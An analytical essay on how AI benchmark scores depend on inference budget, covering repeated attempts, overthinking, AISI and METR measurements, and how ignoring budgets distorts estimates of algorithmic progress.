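If 3 of n = 10 attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that k = 2 attempts drawn at random without replacement include a correct one is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Averaging this chance over problems for each k up to n gives the whole curve from a single batch of attempts.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, an open model from DeepSeek raised its coverage (the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt) from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Unit tests checked the repairs, so a user with the same tests could have achieved the same gain.

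Coverage is much less informative when no such check exists. On MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, went from 82.9% coverage with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because more common wrong answers outvote it. With scoring models, accuracy can even fall as attempts increase, because, as Hariri and colleagues point out, a larger pool of candidates contains more wrong answers that an imperfect scorer rates highly.

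Even a check on correctness can be wrong, and the chance that it accepts a wrong answer grows with the number of attempts. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, 100 wrong attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution, though their results were similar without those problems. McFadyen and colleagues looked for false successes in Humanity's Last Exam, where a language model grades the answers. The grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong submissions, which would add at most half a percentage point to the score over ten attempts.

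This problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, because guessing works. GPQA questions have four options, so someone who guesses at random five times hits the right one 76% of the time. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 48.1% on GPQA Diamond, but 74.2% if a perfect checker chose the best of five attempts, which is 3.5 points below the average of the best reasoning model they tested. Their result on 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle that is very hard to guess, is more informative. Taking the best of five attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 13.0% to 35.1%, while the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96.1%.

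### Curves that fall

If a user receives only the model's final answer, more reasoning can in principle do harm, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for this effect, called overthinking, in two open models with 32 billion parameters, R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. To control the length of the reasoning, they appended the word "Wait" if a model stopped reasoning early, and made it answer when it reached the budget. They tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500.

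| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that each additional 500 tokens adds less than the previous 500, as it would on any log-linear curve. For each doubling of the token budget, R1-32B gains about 5 points at first, then 8.7 from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 7.3 from 4,000 to 8,000, and only 1.1 from 8,000 to 16,000, so its score follows the usual S-shaped curve with a plateau.

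The evidence for a decline after the peak near 12,000 tokens is weak. Each of the 60 AIME problems is worth 1.7 points, so R1-32B's drop of 0.9 is about half a problem. The study gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for this drop, which is hard to believe with so few problems. It also reports 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong from 12,000 tokens onwards. A net loss of 55 correct answers would have cut accuracy by about 90 points, so these counts and the accuracy figures can't describe the same set of answers. On GPQA Diamond, R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions out of 198.

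To check that the decline wasn't caused by the forcing, they looked at 312 long answers that R1-32B wrote without being forced to continue. Accuracy was 52.1% for answers of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But harder problems would produce the same pattern, because they lead to both longer answers and more errors. They also manually read 80 cases in which the model's answer changed from right to wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it, which is better evidence that overthinking exists.

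*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) classifies a trend as falling only if accuracy drops by more than 2 points and the confidence intervals don't overlap. A change of under 2 points counts as flat, and a larger change with overlapping intervals counts as noisy. By this rule, both AIME declines are flat, and the one on GPQA Diamond is almost certainly noisy. The study did find that accuracy fell with longer reasoning on tasks designed to cause such a decline, but accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

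For most fits, it seems reasonable to treat the part after the peak as a plateau. The peak's position depends on the model and the task. On MATH problems, the best budget for R1-32B ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest.

### AISI's measurements on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues applied one simple procedure to many current benchmarks, with much larger budgets. In the main experiment, they ran six models on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They added AISI's existing data on cyber tasks, which covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges and five models on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string. The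 study covered twelve models in all, the latest of which was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. They covered input, output and reasoning tokens, so the history an agent reread also counted. The harness compacted a conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens. Reasoning effort was high throughout, with 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. The curves therefore measure the effect of longer runs but not of longer reasoning within a call.

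A run could include up to 999 submissions. Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one, the harness returned the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission, with a prompt to improve the answer or try another approach. In the other, it reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first success. The cyber data had only the second condition. Users have comparable feedback when they can run tests or check a proof, but not when they ask a question that nobody else can answer.

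For each run j, let s_j be the best score of any submission and κ_j the number of tokens at which the run first reached it. The curve for one run, and the average over n runs, are

S_j(I) = s_j if κ_j ≤ I, and 0 otherwise

S(I) = (1/n)·Σ S_j(I)

This is the single-long-run method with credit for any correct submission, so the curves can't fall as the budget grows. This rule is generous in the condition without feedback, because a model may submit a correct answer and later replace it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against doctors' criteria. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct repair tended to keep it. The comparisons between budgets were the same under all three scoring rules.

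For each benchmark, the study compares the score at the cap with that at a typical published budget. The gains below are averages over the six models and both conditions, with the spread the study reports. The last column divides the gain by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
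|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor guide to any one model's gain. FrontierMath also has only 12 tasks here, so each is worth 8.3 points. All 12 are public, and newer models may have seen them in training.

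The TerminalBench score rose little, but the study extended the budget by a factor of only 1.4. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to that on FrontierMath, though an estimate from such a narrow range is rough. The typical budget is also rather high. It corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest of any task, while half the tasks have limits of 15 minutes or less. By contrast, the HealthBench score barely moved when the budget grew by a factor of more than 600.

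To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope over the last doubling before the cap:

g_cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log10(2)

A score that rises from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 60.6% at 10 million is improving by about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Anything below 1 point counts as a plateau. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and the newer ones mostly kept improving.

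The 1-point threshold is very sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five runs each, it is enough for two of the 500 runs to first succeed in the second half of the budget to pass it. On FrontierMath, one run out of 60 is enough. Agreement across all the models on a benchmark is some evidence, but the result for a single model can easily be due to chance.

A plateau can also come from the stopping rule, because a larger budget can't help a run that has already stopped. To avoid endless loops, the harness ended a run once a separate model judged that the last three or more submissions were equivalent. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath runs and 98% of Humanity's Last Exam runs ended this way, many of them long before the budget ran out. On TerminalBench, where every model was still improving, 34% of runs without feedback used the whole budget.

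Much of the improvement came from the chance to submit again. Between the first submission and the best result, the solve rate rose by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, by just over 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by 10.4 on TerminalBench and by 6.4 on FrontierMath. For HealthBench, a score above the median counted as a solution. HealthBench reached 90% of its gain within three submissions. These probably fit within the typical 16,000 tokens, which would explain why resubmission helps on HealthBench while a larger budget doesn't. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The study had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't work through the options. The curve without feedback is the relevant one for a user who can't check answers. On this benchmark, its gain beyond the typical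 budget is 8.3 points instead of 15.5.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models have higher curves on most of these benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task. For each benchmark, they regressed each measure on release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, at average difficulty. It omits The Last Ones, which is a single task.

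| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens needed | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +48.8 | × 0.25 | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | × 0.67 | +14.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | × 0.81 | +10.2 |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | × 0.68 (not significant) | +60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | × 1.07 (not significant) | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | × 0.51 | +0.9 (not significant) |

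Reach grew on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Token use fell on four, sharply on the cyber tasks and modestly on the two software benchmarks. The researchers conclude that newer models mainly solve more tasks, and solve them more consistently, rather than solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. Newer models also reach harder tasks, which may need more tokens and so could hide some savings. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on tasks every model could solve, and the effect of release date on token use stayed much the same. They couldn't do this for FrontierMath, where only four tasks qualified.

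In the ten-task example, greater efficiency lowers every threshold and moves the whole curve left. Greater reach lets the model solve tasks that previously had no threshold within the tested range, which raises the top of the curve. A test with a small cap would miss most gains in reach, which is one reason the study recommends comparing model generations over a wide range of budgets.

Whether a difference counts as reach or efficiency depends on the cap, however. Suppose an old model needs 12 million tokens for a task and a new one needs 3 million. Under a cap of 10 million, the old model never solves the task, so the difference counts as reach. Under a cap of 20 million, the same difference would count as a fourfold gain in efficiency. Some of the growth in reach may therefore be efficiency gains that a higher cap would have revealed, especially on benchmarks where scores were still rising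 at the cap.

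## Choosing one number to stand for a curve

The usual fit takes one score S per model, but a careful test produces a score curve. The analyst has to reduce the curve to one number, and two sensible ways of doing so can rank the same models in opposite orders. A 2026 note by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists the options with a formula for each. Some use only the model's own curve, while others compare it with the results of people who do the same task.

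An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two models attempt the same tasks and are scored on the percentage they solve. Model A scores 40 with 100,000 tokens per task and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens until its score levels off at 50. Model B scores 30 with 100,000 tokens and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase until its score levels off at 75.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
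|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 million | 50 | 45 |
| 10 million | 50 | 60 |
| 100 million | 50 | 75 |

A leads up to about 2.2 million tokens, where B reaches 50 and overtakes it. Suppose B came out a year after A and both used the same training compute. The fit's estimate of algorithmic progress, d, would then be −5 points a year if S is the score at 1 million tokens, +10 at 10 million and +25 at 100 million.

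### Scores at a chosen point

Most evaluations report S(I₀), the score at a fixed inference budget I₀ that is the same for every model. This is the easiest number to use in a fit, and it is enough for most purposes if every curve levels off below I₀, since the exact budget then makes no difference. But the choice of I₀ can determine which model scores higher if the curves are still rising, as it does for A and B.

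The choice of I₀ also affects how well the test separates models, because all models fail the hard tasks on a very small budget and the best models may solve nearly everything on a very large one. AISI deliberately chose its cap of 2.5 million tokens on cyber tasks as a compromise between these extremes.

A second option is the score at the plateau, which is S(I) at a budget where the slope has fallen below some small threshold. A scores 50 and B scores 75. This number measures what a model can do given as long a run as it needs. But B needs 100 million tokens to reach its plateau and A needs 1 million, and the two scores don't reflect that hundredfold difference.

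The plateau score is undefined for a model that never levels off within the tested range. In practice, testers then report the score at the largest budget they could run. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would give B a score of 60, although B was still gaining 15 points per tenfold increase in budget. The tester should label this a score at a fixed budget and publish the final slope with it.

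### Expenditure at a fixed score, and the slope

Instead of fixing the budget, the analyst can fix a target score s* and find the smallest budget that reaches it. For the two models, up to their plateaus, this is

I_A(s*) = 100,000 · 10^((s* − 40)/10)

I_B(s*) = 100,000 · 10^((s* − 30)/15)

A reaches a score of 45 with about 316,000 tokens and B with 1 million, about 3.2 times as many. This ratio depends on the target score. B needs 4.6 times as many tokens as A to reach 40, and 2.2 times as many to reach 50. B reaches 60 with 10 million tokens, while A does not reach 60 at any budget.

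This measure suits questions about how fast the budget needed for a given capability falls. METR points out that it would be enough to describe progress if each new generation of models only moved the curve to the left by some factor. In the AISI measurements, newer models differed from older ones mainly in which tasks they could solve at all, which suggests that progress is more than such a shift.

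Dropping models that miss the target from a regression removes the weakest models and probably understates progress. A censored regression, which can use values known only to exceed some limit, is usually better. However, it still treats A as if it would reach 60 with a large enough budget, which is false here.

The slope g, or return to expenditure, is 10 for A and 15 for B. It is useful when scores show no sign of levelling off. For curves that follow a power law, the corresponding number is the elasticity, the fixed percentage by which the score rises with each 1% increase in budget. Both ignore the level of the curve, so neither is a good dependent variable by itself. A model that rose from 5 to 20 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens would have the same slope as B but be much worse. The slope also depends on where the tester measures it. A's slope is 10 below 1 million tokens and zero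 above, so its average over the whole table is 3.3.

### Score net of cost

If the analyst knows what a solved task is worth, the budget can be chosen separately for each model. Let c be the price per token and v the value of one point on one task. The score net of cost is

S_net = max over I of [S(I) − c·I/v]

On a log-linear curve, the best budget is v·g/(2.3·c) if the curve has not levelled off before that point. Beyond this budget, extra tokens would cost more than the points they add are worth.

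Suppose both models cost $10 per million tokens and a solved task is worth $100, so each point is worth $1. A does best with about 434,000 tokens, where it scores 46.4 and costs $4.34, leaving a net score of 42.0. B does best with about 651,000 tokens, for a net score of 35.7. If a solved task is worth $1,000, A's best net score is 49.0, when it runs to its plateau, and B's is 50.7, with 6.5 million tokens. The two models' best net scores are equal when a solved task is worth about $730.

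This measure evaluates each model at the budget a sensible customer would choose. But few analysts know v, and it differs between customers. Prices also change, so an old model's net score can rise even if the model stays the same. Points may also differ in value, since a step from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than one from 40% to 45%. For such cases, METR suggests replacing a success probability p with −log10(1 − p), which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%.

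Cost-of-pass avoids having to put a value on a solved task. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for model m and problem p as

v(m, p) = C_m(p) / R_m(p)

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, 1/R is the average number of attempts until the first success, so the ratio is the expected cost of one correct answer. An attempt that costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $4. If R is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

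Applying this formula to a benchmark average would be a mistake, because A may solve the same tasks on every attempt and never solve the others. With 100,000 tokens, A costs $1 per task and solves 40% of them, so the formula gives $2.50. With 1 million tokens it gives $20, which makes the smaller budget look eight times better. But if A always solves the same 40% with the smaller budget, retrying with that budget would never solve the 10% of tasks that only the larger budget solves.

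Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost for each problem and then average. They include a human expert as an alternative, which keeps the average finite. On the 2024 AIME problems, using either OpenAI's o3-mini or the expert, whichever was cheaper for each problem, would have cost $2.03 per correct answer, compared with $14.01 if GPT-4o replaced o3-mini. On two-digit addition, by contrast, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was good enough for the task. These figures are for early 2025 models and prices.

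Cost-of-pass assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and stop, which limits it to tasks where answers can be checked reliably. It is also hard to measure when successes are rare. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, its first eight attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time, and a tester who stopped there would record an infinite cost.

### Time horizons and the need for a plateau

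METR also measures models by their time horizon, mainly on software tasks and at 50% reliability instead of AISI's 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks and marked every run as a success or failure. They then fitted

P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h and β are fitted separately for each model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

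The model's inference budget does not appear in this formula. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for the success rate to level off, and most of their models levelled off far below the limit. A time horizon of this kind is a plateau score in units of human time. The rule worked well for those models, and more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost at $143.61 an hour. Ord sees the same pattern in a later METR chart for GPT-5, where the agents' horizons eventually stall however much is spent, while the human labour for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task.

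The rule fails for a model that keeps improving at the limit, because h then depends on where the tester put the limit. The fitted curves show roughly how much. The 80% horizons in the study were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.86. With that β, a larger budget that raised success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length would multiply the horizon by 1.6. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate at which a factor of 1.6 is about three months of progress.

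A curve can also level off because the test has too few hard tasks. If a model already solves almost every task, more tokens can't raise its score much, even if they would help on harder work. METR's updated suite has 228 tasks, and the newest models already failed relatively few of them. In that suite, 31 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that testers now run each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and then check whether the model had enough tokens. It also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, so analysts should be careful with time horizons near that level, whatever the token limit was.

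One solution is to report the horizon h as a function of the budget instead of as a single number. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* plots progress this way, and uses cost as a fraction of human cost to tell longer thinking apart from larger tasks.

### Putting people on the same axis

If people's scores also rise with spending, the analyst can compare two curves instead of one curve and a threshold. This requires a common unit, usually dollars. In the invented example, A and B cost $10 per million tokens, so 100,000 tokens cost $1. If a human expert gains one point for every $5 of paid work, the expert needs $250 to reach A's plateau and $375 to reach B's.

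| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost of the model's score at 1 million tokens | $250 | $225 |
| Human cost of the model's score at 10 million tokens | $250 | $300 |
| Expenditure horizon | $250 | $340 |
| Largest saving over a human | $240 | $231 |
| Human cost divided by model cost, at a score of 45 | 71 | 22.5 |
| Human cost divided by model cost, at a score of 60 | never reaches 60 | 3 |

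The first two rows are what METR calls a continuous time horizon, here in dollars instead of hours. It uses the model's exact score instead of only pass or fail, as the ordinary time horizon does, so it needs fewer runs to tell two models apart. But it fixes the model's budget, and the order of A and B again depends on the budget chosen.

The expenditure horizon removes that choice. With S_M for the model's curve and S_H for the human one, it is

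X = the largest x for which S_M(x) ≥ S_H(x)

Each dollar figure on the axis is the budget for the model and, separately, for a person. A customer gets more from the model at budgets below X and more from the person at budgets above it.

The saving is the largest amount by which the cost of paying humans to reach the model's score exceeds the model's own cost. B has the longer expenditure horizon, but A saves slightly more because it reaches its plateau for $10. A customer who could switch from model to human partway through would care about the saving. METR prefers the horizon as its headline measure because the horizon is easier to explain and estimate.

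The expenditure horizon is finite only if the two curves cross. They usually do, because agents at present tend to do well on small budgets and fall behind people on large ones. An agent that beat people at every budget would have no finite horizon. The ratio in the last two rows would still work for such an agent, although it depends on the target score. If the curves are nearly parallel where they cross, a small error in either can change the horizon a lot.

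### METR's NanoGPT experiment

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) applies the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. Most recent gains came in small steps, which makes it possible to estimate a steady price for progress.

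METR interviewed two of the leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind each contribution, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The model had underestimated the hours for the six improvements, so METR corrected its figure to about 16. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 per 1%. The figure leaves out much of the background work, such as the research papers that inspired some of the ideas.

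Six models then worked as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run cost up to about $10,000 over five days. Because training times vary by chance, an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster. METR re-ran the promising ones at least 40 times and kept only the gains that held up. None of the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with a speedup of about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speedup.

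Even if an agent is good value at $1,000, running it several times doesn't get a lab much further. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once an agent has found the easy ones in one run, little is left for the next. The results fit this explanation. The agents spent much of their effort adjusting settings, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

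The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved, but at $1,000 it reverses. The horizons themselves change even more. Between the first two rows, the human price rises by a factor of 2.5 and Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27. An agent progresses in steps, so a slightly different human line can cross the agent's curve before its main discoveries instead of after them. The $14,400 figure is also beyond the range of the runs and is based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have kept its final speedup. Because there was only one run per model and METR considers the human price highly uncertain, these figures demonstrate the method more than they rank the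 models.

A fit that includes inference budgets has the further problem that the dollars on the axis mostly did not buy inference, because experiments on rented GPUs made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better harness to waste less on experiments but not to change the horizons much. The tested models are also no longer the newest. The Decoder notes that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are missing from the study. The finding that agents had contributed little compared with about $250,000 of human work therefore applies to an earlier generation.

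### Which number to use

A forecaster who wants to know the highest capability a developer could reach with a given model should use the plateau score. If the curve is still rising at the largest tested budget, the score there is a lower bound, and the forecaster should treat it as one in the fit. The ECI's rule of keeping the highest score is meant to estimate the same quantity, but it doesn't include a check that each model had a large enough budget to reach its plateau.

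For questions about what people can afford, the budget should be in dollars, with all prices from the same date. The score at a fixed price is the safest choice when customers differ in how much they value a solved task. When they all value it equally, the score net of cost is better, because it doesn't require extra spending on a cheap model that wouldn't benefit from it. Expenditure at a fixed score directly shows how fast the price of an existing ability falls. On tasks with a reliable check, cost-of-pass does the same and accounts for retries. Comparisons with human labour add the uncertainty of a second curve, so they are worth using only when the question is whether to use a model or a person.

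Comparisons across generations need the same harness and budget for every model. Ideally, each model is tested at two budgets, a small one that the oldest models can use fully and a large one near the most the tester can afford. The analyst then runs a separate fit for each budget, using the scores at that budget as S. If d is much larger at the large budget, newer models have improved mainly on work that takes many tokens, and no single rate of progress describes both ends of the curve.

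## Working out how much an ignored budget distorts the fit

If every score in a dataset comes from the same inference budget, an analyst can leave the budget out of the equation. Most datasets mix budgets, and a fit without a budget term then adds the budget's effect to its other coefficients. An analyst can estimate the resulting error with a little algebra, using only the slope of the score curve and a rough idea of how budgets changed across the sample.

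### The formula for the error

Suppose that scores really follow

S = a + b·log10(C) + g·log10(I) + e

where C is training compute, I is the inference budget and e is noise unrelated to either. Write x for log10(C) and z for log10(I). An analyst without budget data fits a straight line to S and x, and least squares gives the slope

b̂ = Cov(S, x) / Var(x)

Here Var(x) is the variance of x, a measure of its spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Now replace S with its true equation. The constant a drops out, the noise averages to zero, and what remains is

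b̂ = b + g·Cov(z, x) / Var(x)

The fraction is the slope, δ, of a line fitted to z against x. It is how many orders of magnitude inference budget rises, on average, for each order of magnitude of training compute in the sample. The fitted slope is therefore b̂ = b + g·δ. The error, g·δ, is zero if extra budget doesn't raise scores or if budgets are unrelated to training compute.

In a hypothetical case, b is 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute and g is 5 points per tenfold increase in budget. Between the oldest model and the newest, C rises 100-fold and I rises 1,000-fold in step with it, so δ is 1.5 and the fitted slope is 10 + 5 × 1.5 = 17.5. The score rises by 35 points across the sample, 20 from training compute and 15 from the budget, but the analyst attributes all 35 to training compute. The error can't be detected from the fit because all the points lie on one straight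 line.

The slope of 17.5 would still forecast well as long as inference budgets kept growing about 32-fold for each tenfold increase in training compute. If budgets stopped growing, the next tenfold increase would bring 10 points instead of 17.5. If budgets grew faster, the forecast would be too low. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to the best capability scores up to September 2024, and its extrapolation slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They regard reasoning as an algorithmic improvement, but faster growth in inference budgets would have had the same effect on the trend.

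Even a weak correlation can cause a large error when training compute varies little. The formula for δ can also be written as

δ = ρ·σ_z / σ_x

where ρ is the correlation between z and x, and the σ's are their standard deviations. If budgets have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and training compute has a quarter of one, a correlation of 0.3 gives δ = 1.2. With the same b and g as before, the fitted slope is then 16. Samples of leading models can look like this. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had less than three times its training compute.

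### When the fit has a date term

The usual fit also includes the release date t, with coefficient d. The budget's effect can now go to either coefficient. If a regression of z on x and t gives the slopes δ_x and δ_t, then

b̂ = b + g·δ_x

d̂ = d + g·δ_t

If models all have the same training compute but their inference budgets rise 30-fold over time, then with g = 5 the score rises by 5 × log10(30) = 7.4 points. Because training compute hasn't changed, the analyst attributes the whole gain to algorithmic progress. With b = 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, 7.4 points look like a 5.5-fold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods. In general, the spurious increase in effective compute equals the growth in budget raised to the power g/b.

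An analyst who used b = 17.5 from the first invented case, instead of 10, would convert the same 7.4 points into a factor of only 2.6. The published rate of algorithmic progress depends on the ratio d̂/b̂, so errors in the two coefficients can offset each other. In the table, the true values are b = 10, d = 5 points a year and g = 5. The last column is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given score appears to fall each year.

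| Growth in inference budgets | b̂ | d̂ | Apparent annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Half an order of magnitude a year, at any training compute | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| One order of magnitude per order of magnitude of training compute | 15 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Both | 15 | 7.5 | 3.2 |

In the last row, both coefficients are 50% too high, and the rate of algorithmic progress is correct only because the errors happen to cancel. If budgets rise with training compute, leaving them out inflates the rate only when δ_t/δ_x is greater than d/b. So a plausible rate is not evidence that the fit accounts for budgets correctly.

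### Errors in both directions

If an analyst keeps each model's highest score, as the ECI does, the inference budgets behind those scores rise whenever developers add a higher setting or testers use more compute. The resulting gains then appear in the fit as effects of training compute or better methods.

Budgets don't always rise, though. An older ECI table from Epoch AI still shows the settings in its row names. OpenAI's entries go from o1 (high) and GPT-5 (high) to GPT-5.2 (xhigh), while Anthropic's go from 64,000 thinking tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 32,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are limits or labels, so they don't show how much inference compute each model used, but they are reason enough not to assume that budgets grew at the same rate at every developer.

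Training compute can also fall while budgets rise. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. With b = 10 and g = 5 again, suppose a developer halves training compute and the inference budget grows 30-fold. The drop in training compute lowers the score by 3.0 points and the larger budget raises it by 7.4, for a net gain of 4.4. A line through these two models has a slope of about −15 points per tenfold increase in training compute. A few such pairs in a larger sample pull b̂ down. If the fit includes a date term, they also push d̂ up, and both errors make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high.

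A fixed cap brings a different problem. With the same I for every model, Cov(z, x) is zero and the formula gives no error. But the formula assumes that g is the same for all models, while AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets. If g rises by h points each year, the rate of progress at budget I is

d(I) = d(I₀) + h·log10(I/I₀)

where I₀ is the cap. If progress at a cap of 100,000 tokens is 5 points a year and h is 5, progress at 10 million tokens is 15 points a year. The fit at the cap is correct for users who are limited to 100,000 tokens, but it misses two-thirds of the progress for users who can afford 10 million.

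### The case for leaving the budget out

A serious argument against any correction for the budget is that long reasoning helps a model only if training has made that reasoning productive. GPT-4o gained little from 64 attempts at a question, while o1, after reinforcement learning, gained a great deal from longer reasoning. Training therefore raises the score partly by making a larger inference budget useful, and holding the budget at the level of a 2023 chat model would remove that benefit.

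Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten with no loss of performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. Much of the gain also depends on the model writing long answers, so the measured gain would be much smaller if the models were compared at equal token counts.

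The argument is right that training can work through the budget, but it doesn't follow that the uncorrected slope is the right number. There are two effects to estimate. The effect at fixed budget is the change in score when training compute rises tenfold and the inference budget stays the same, which is b. The total effect also includes any budget growth that the extra training itself causes:

total effect = b + g·m

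Here m is the number of orders of magnitude by which a tenfold increase in training compute raises the budget. The uncorrected fit instead uses δ, which includes budget growth from every cause. Budgets may also grow because chips get cheaper, a developer adds a more expensive setting or a tester gets a grant.

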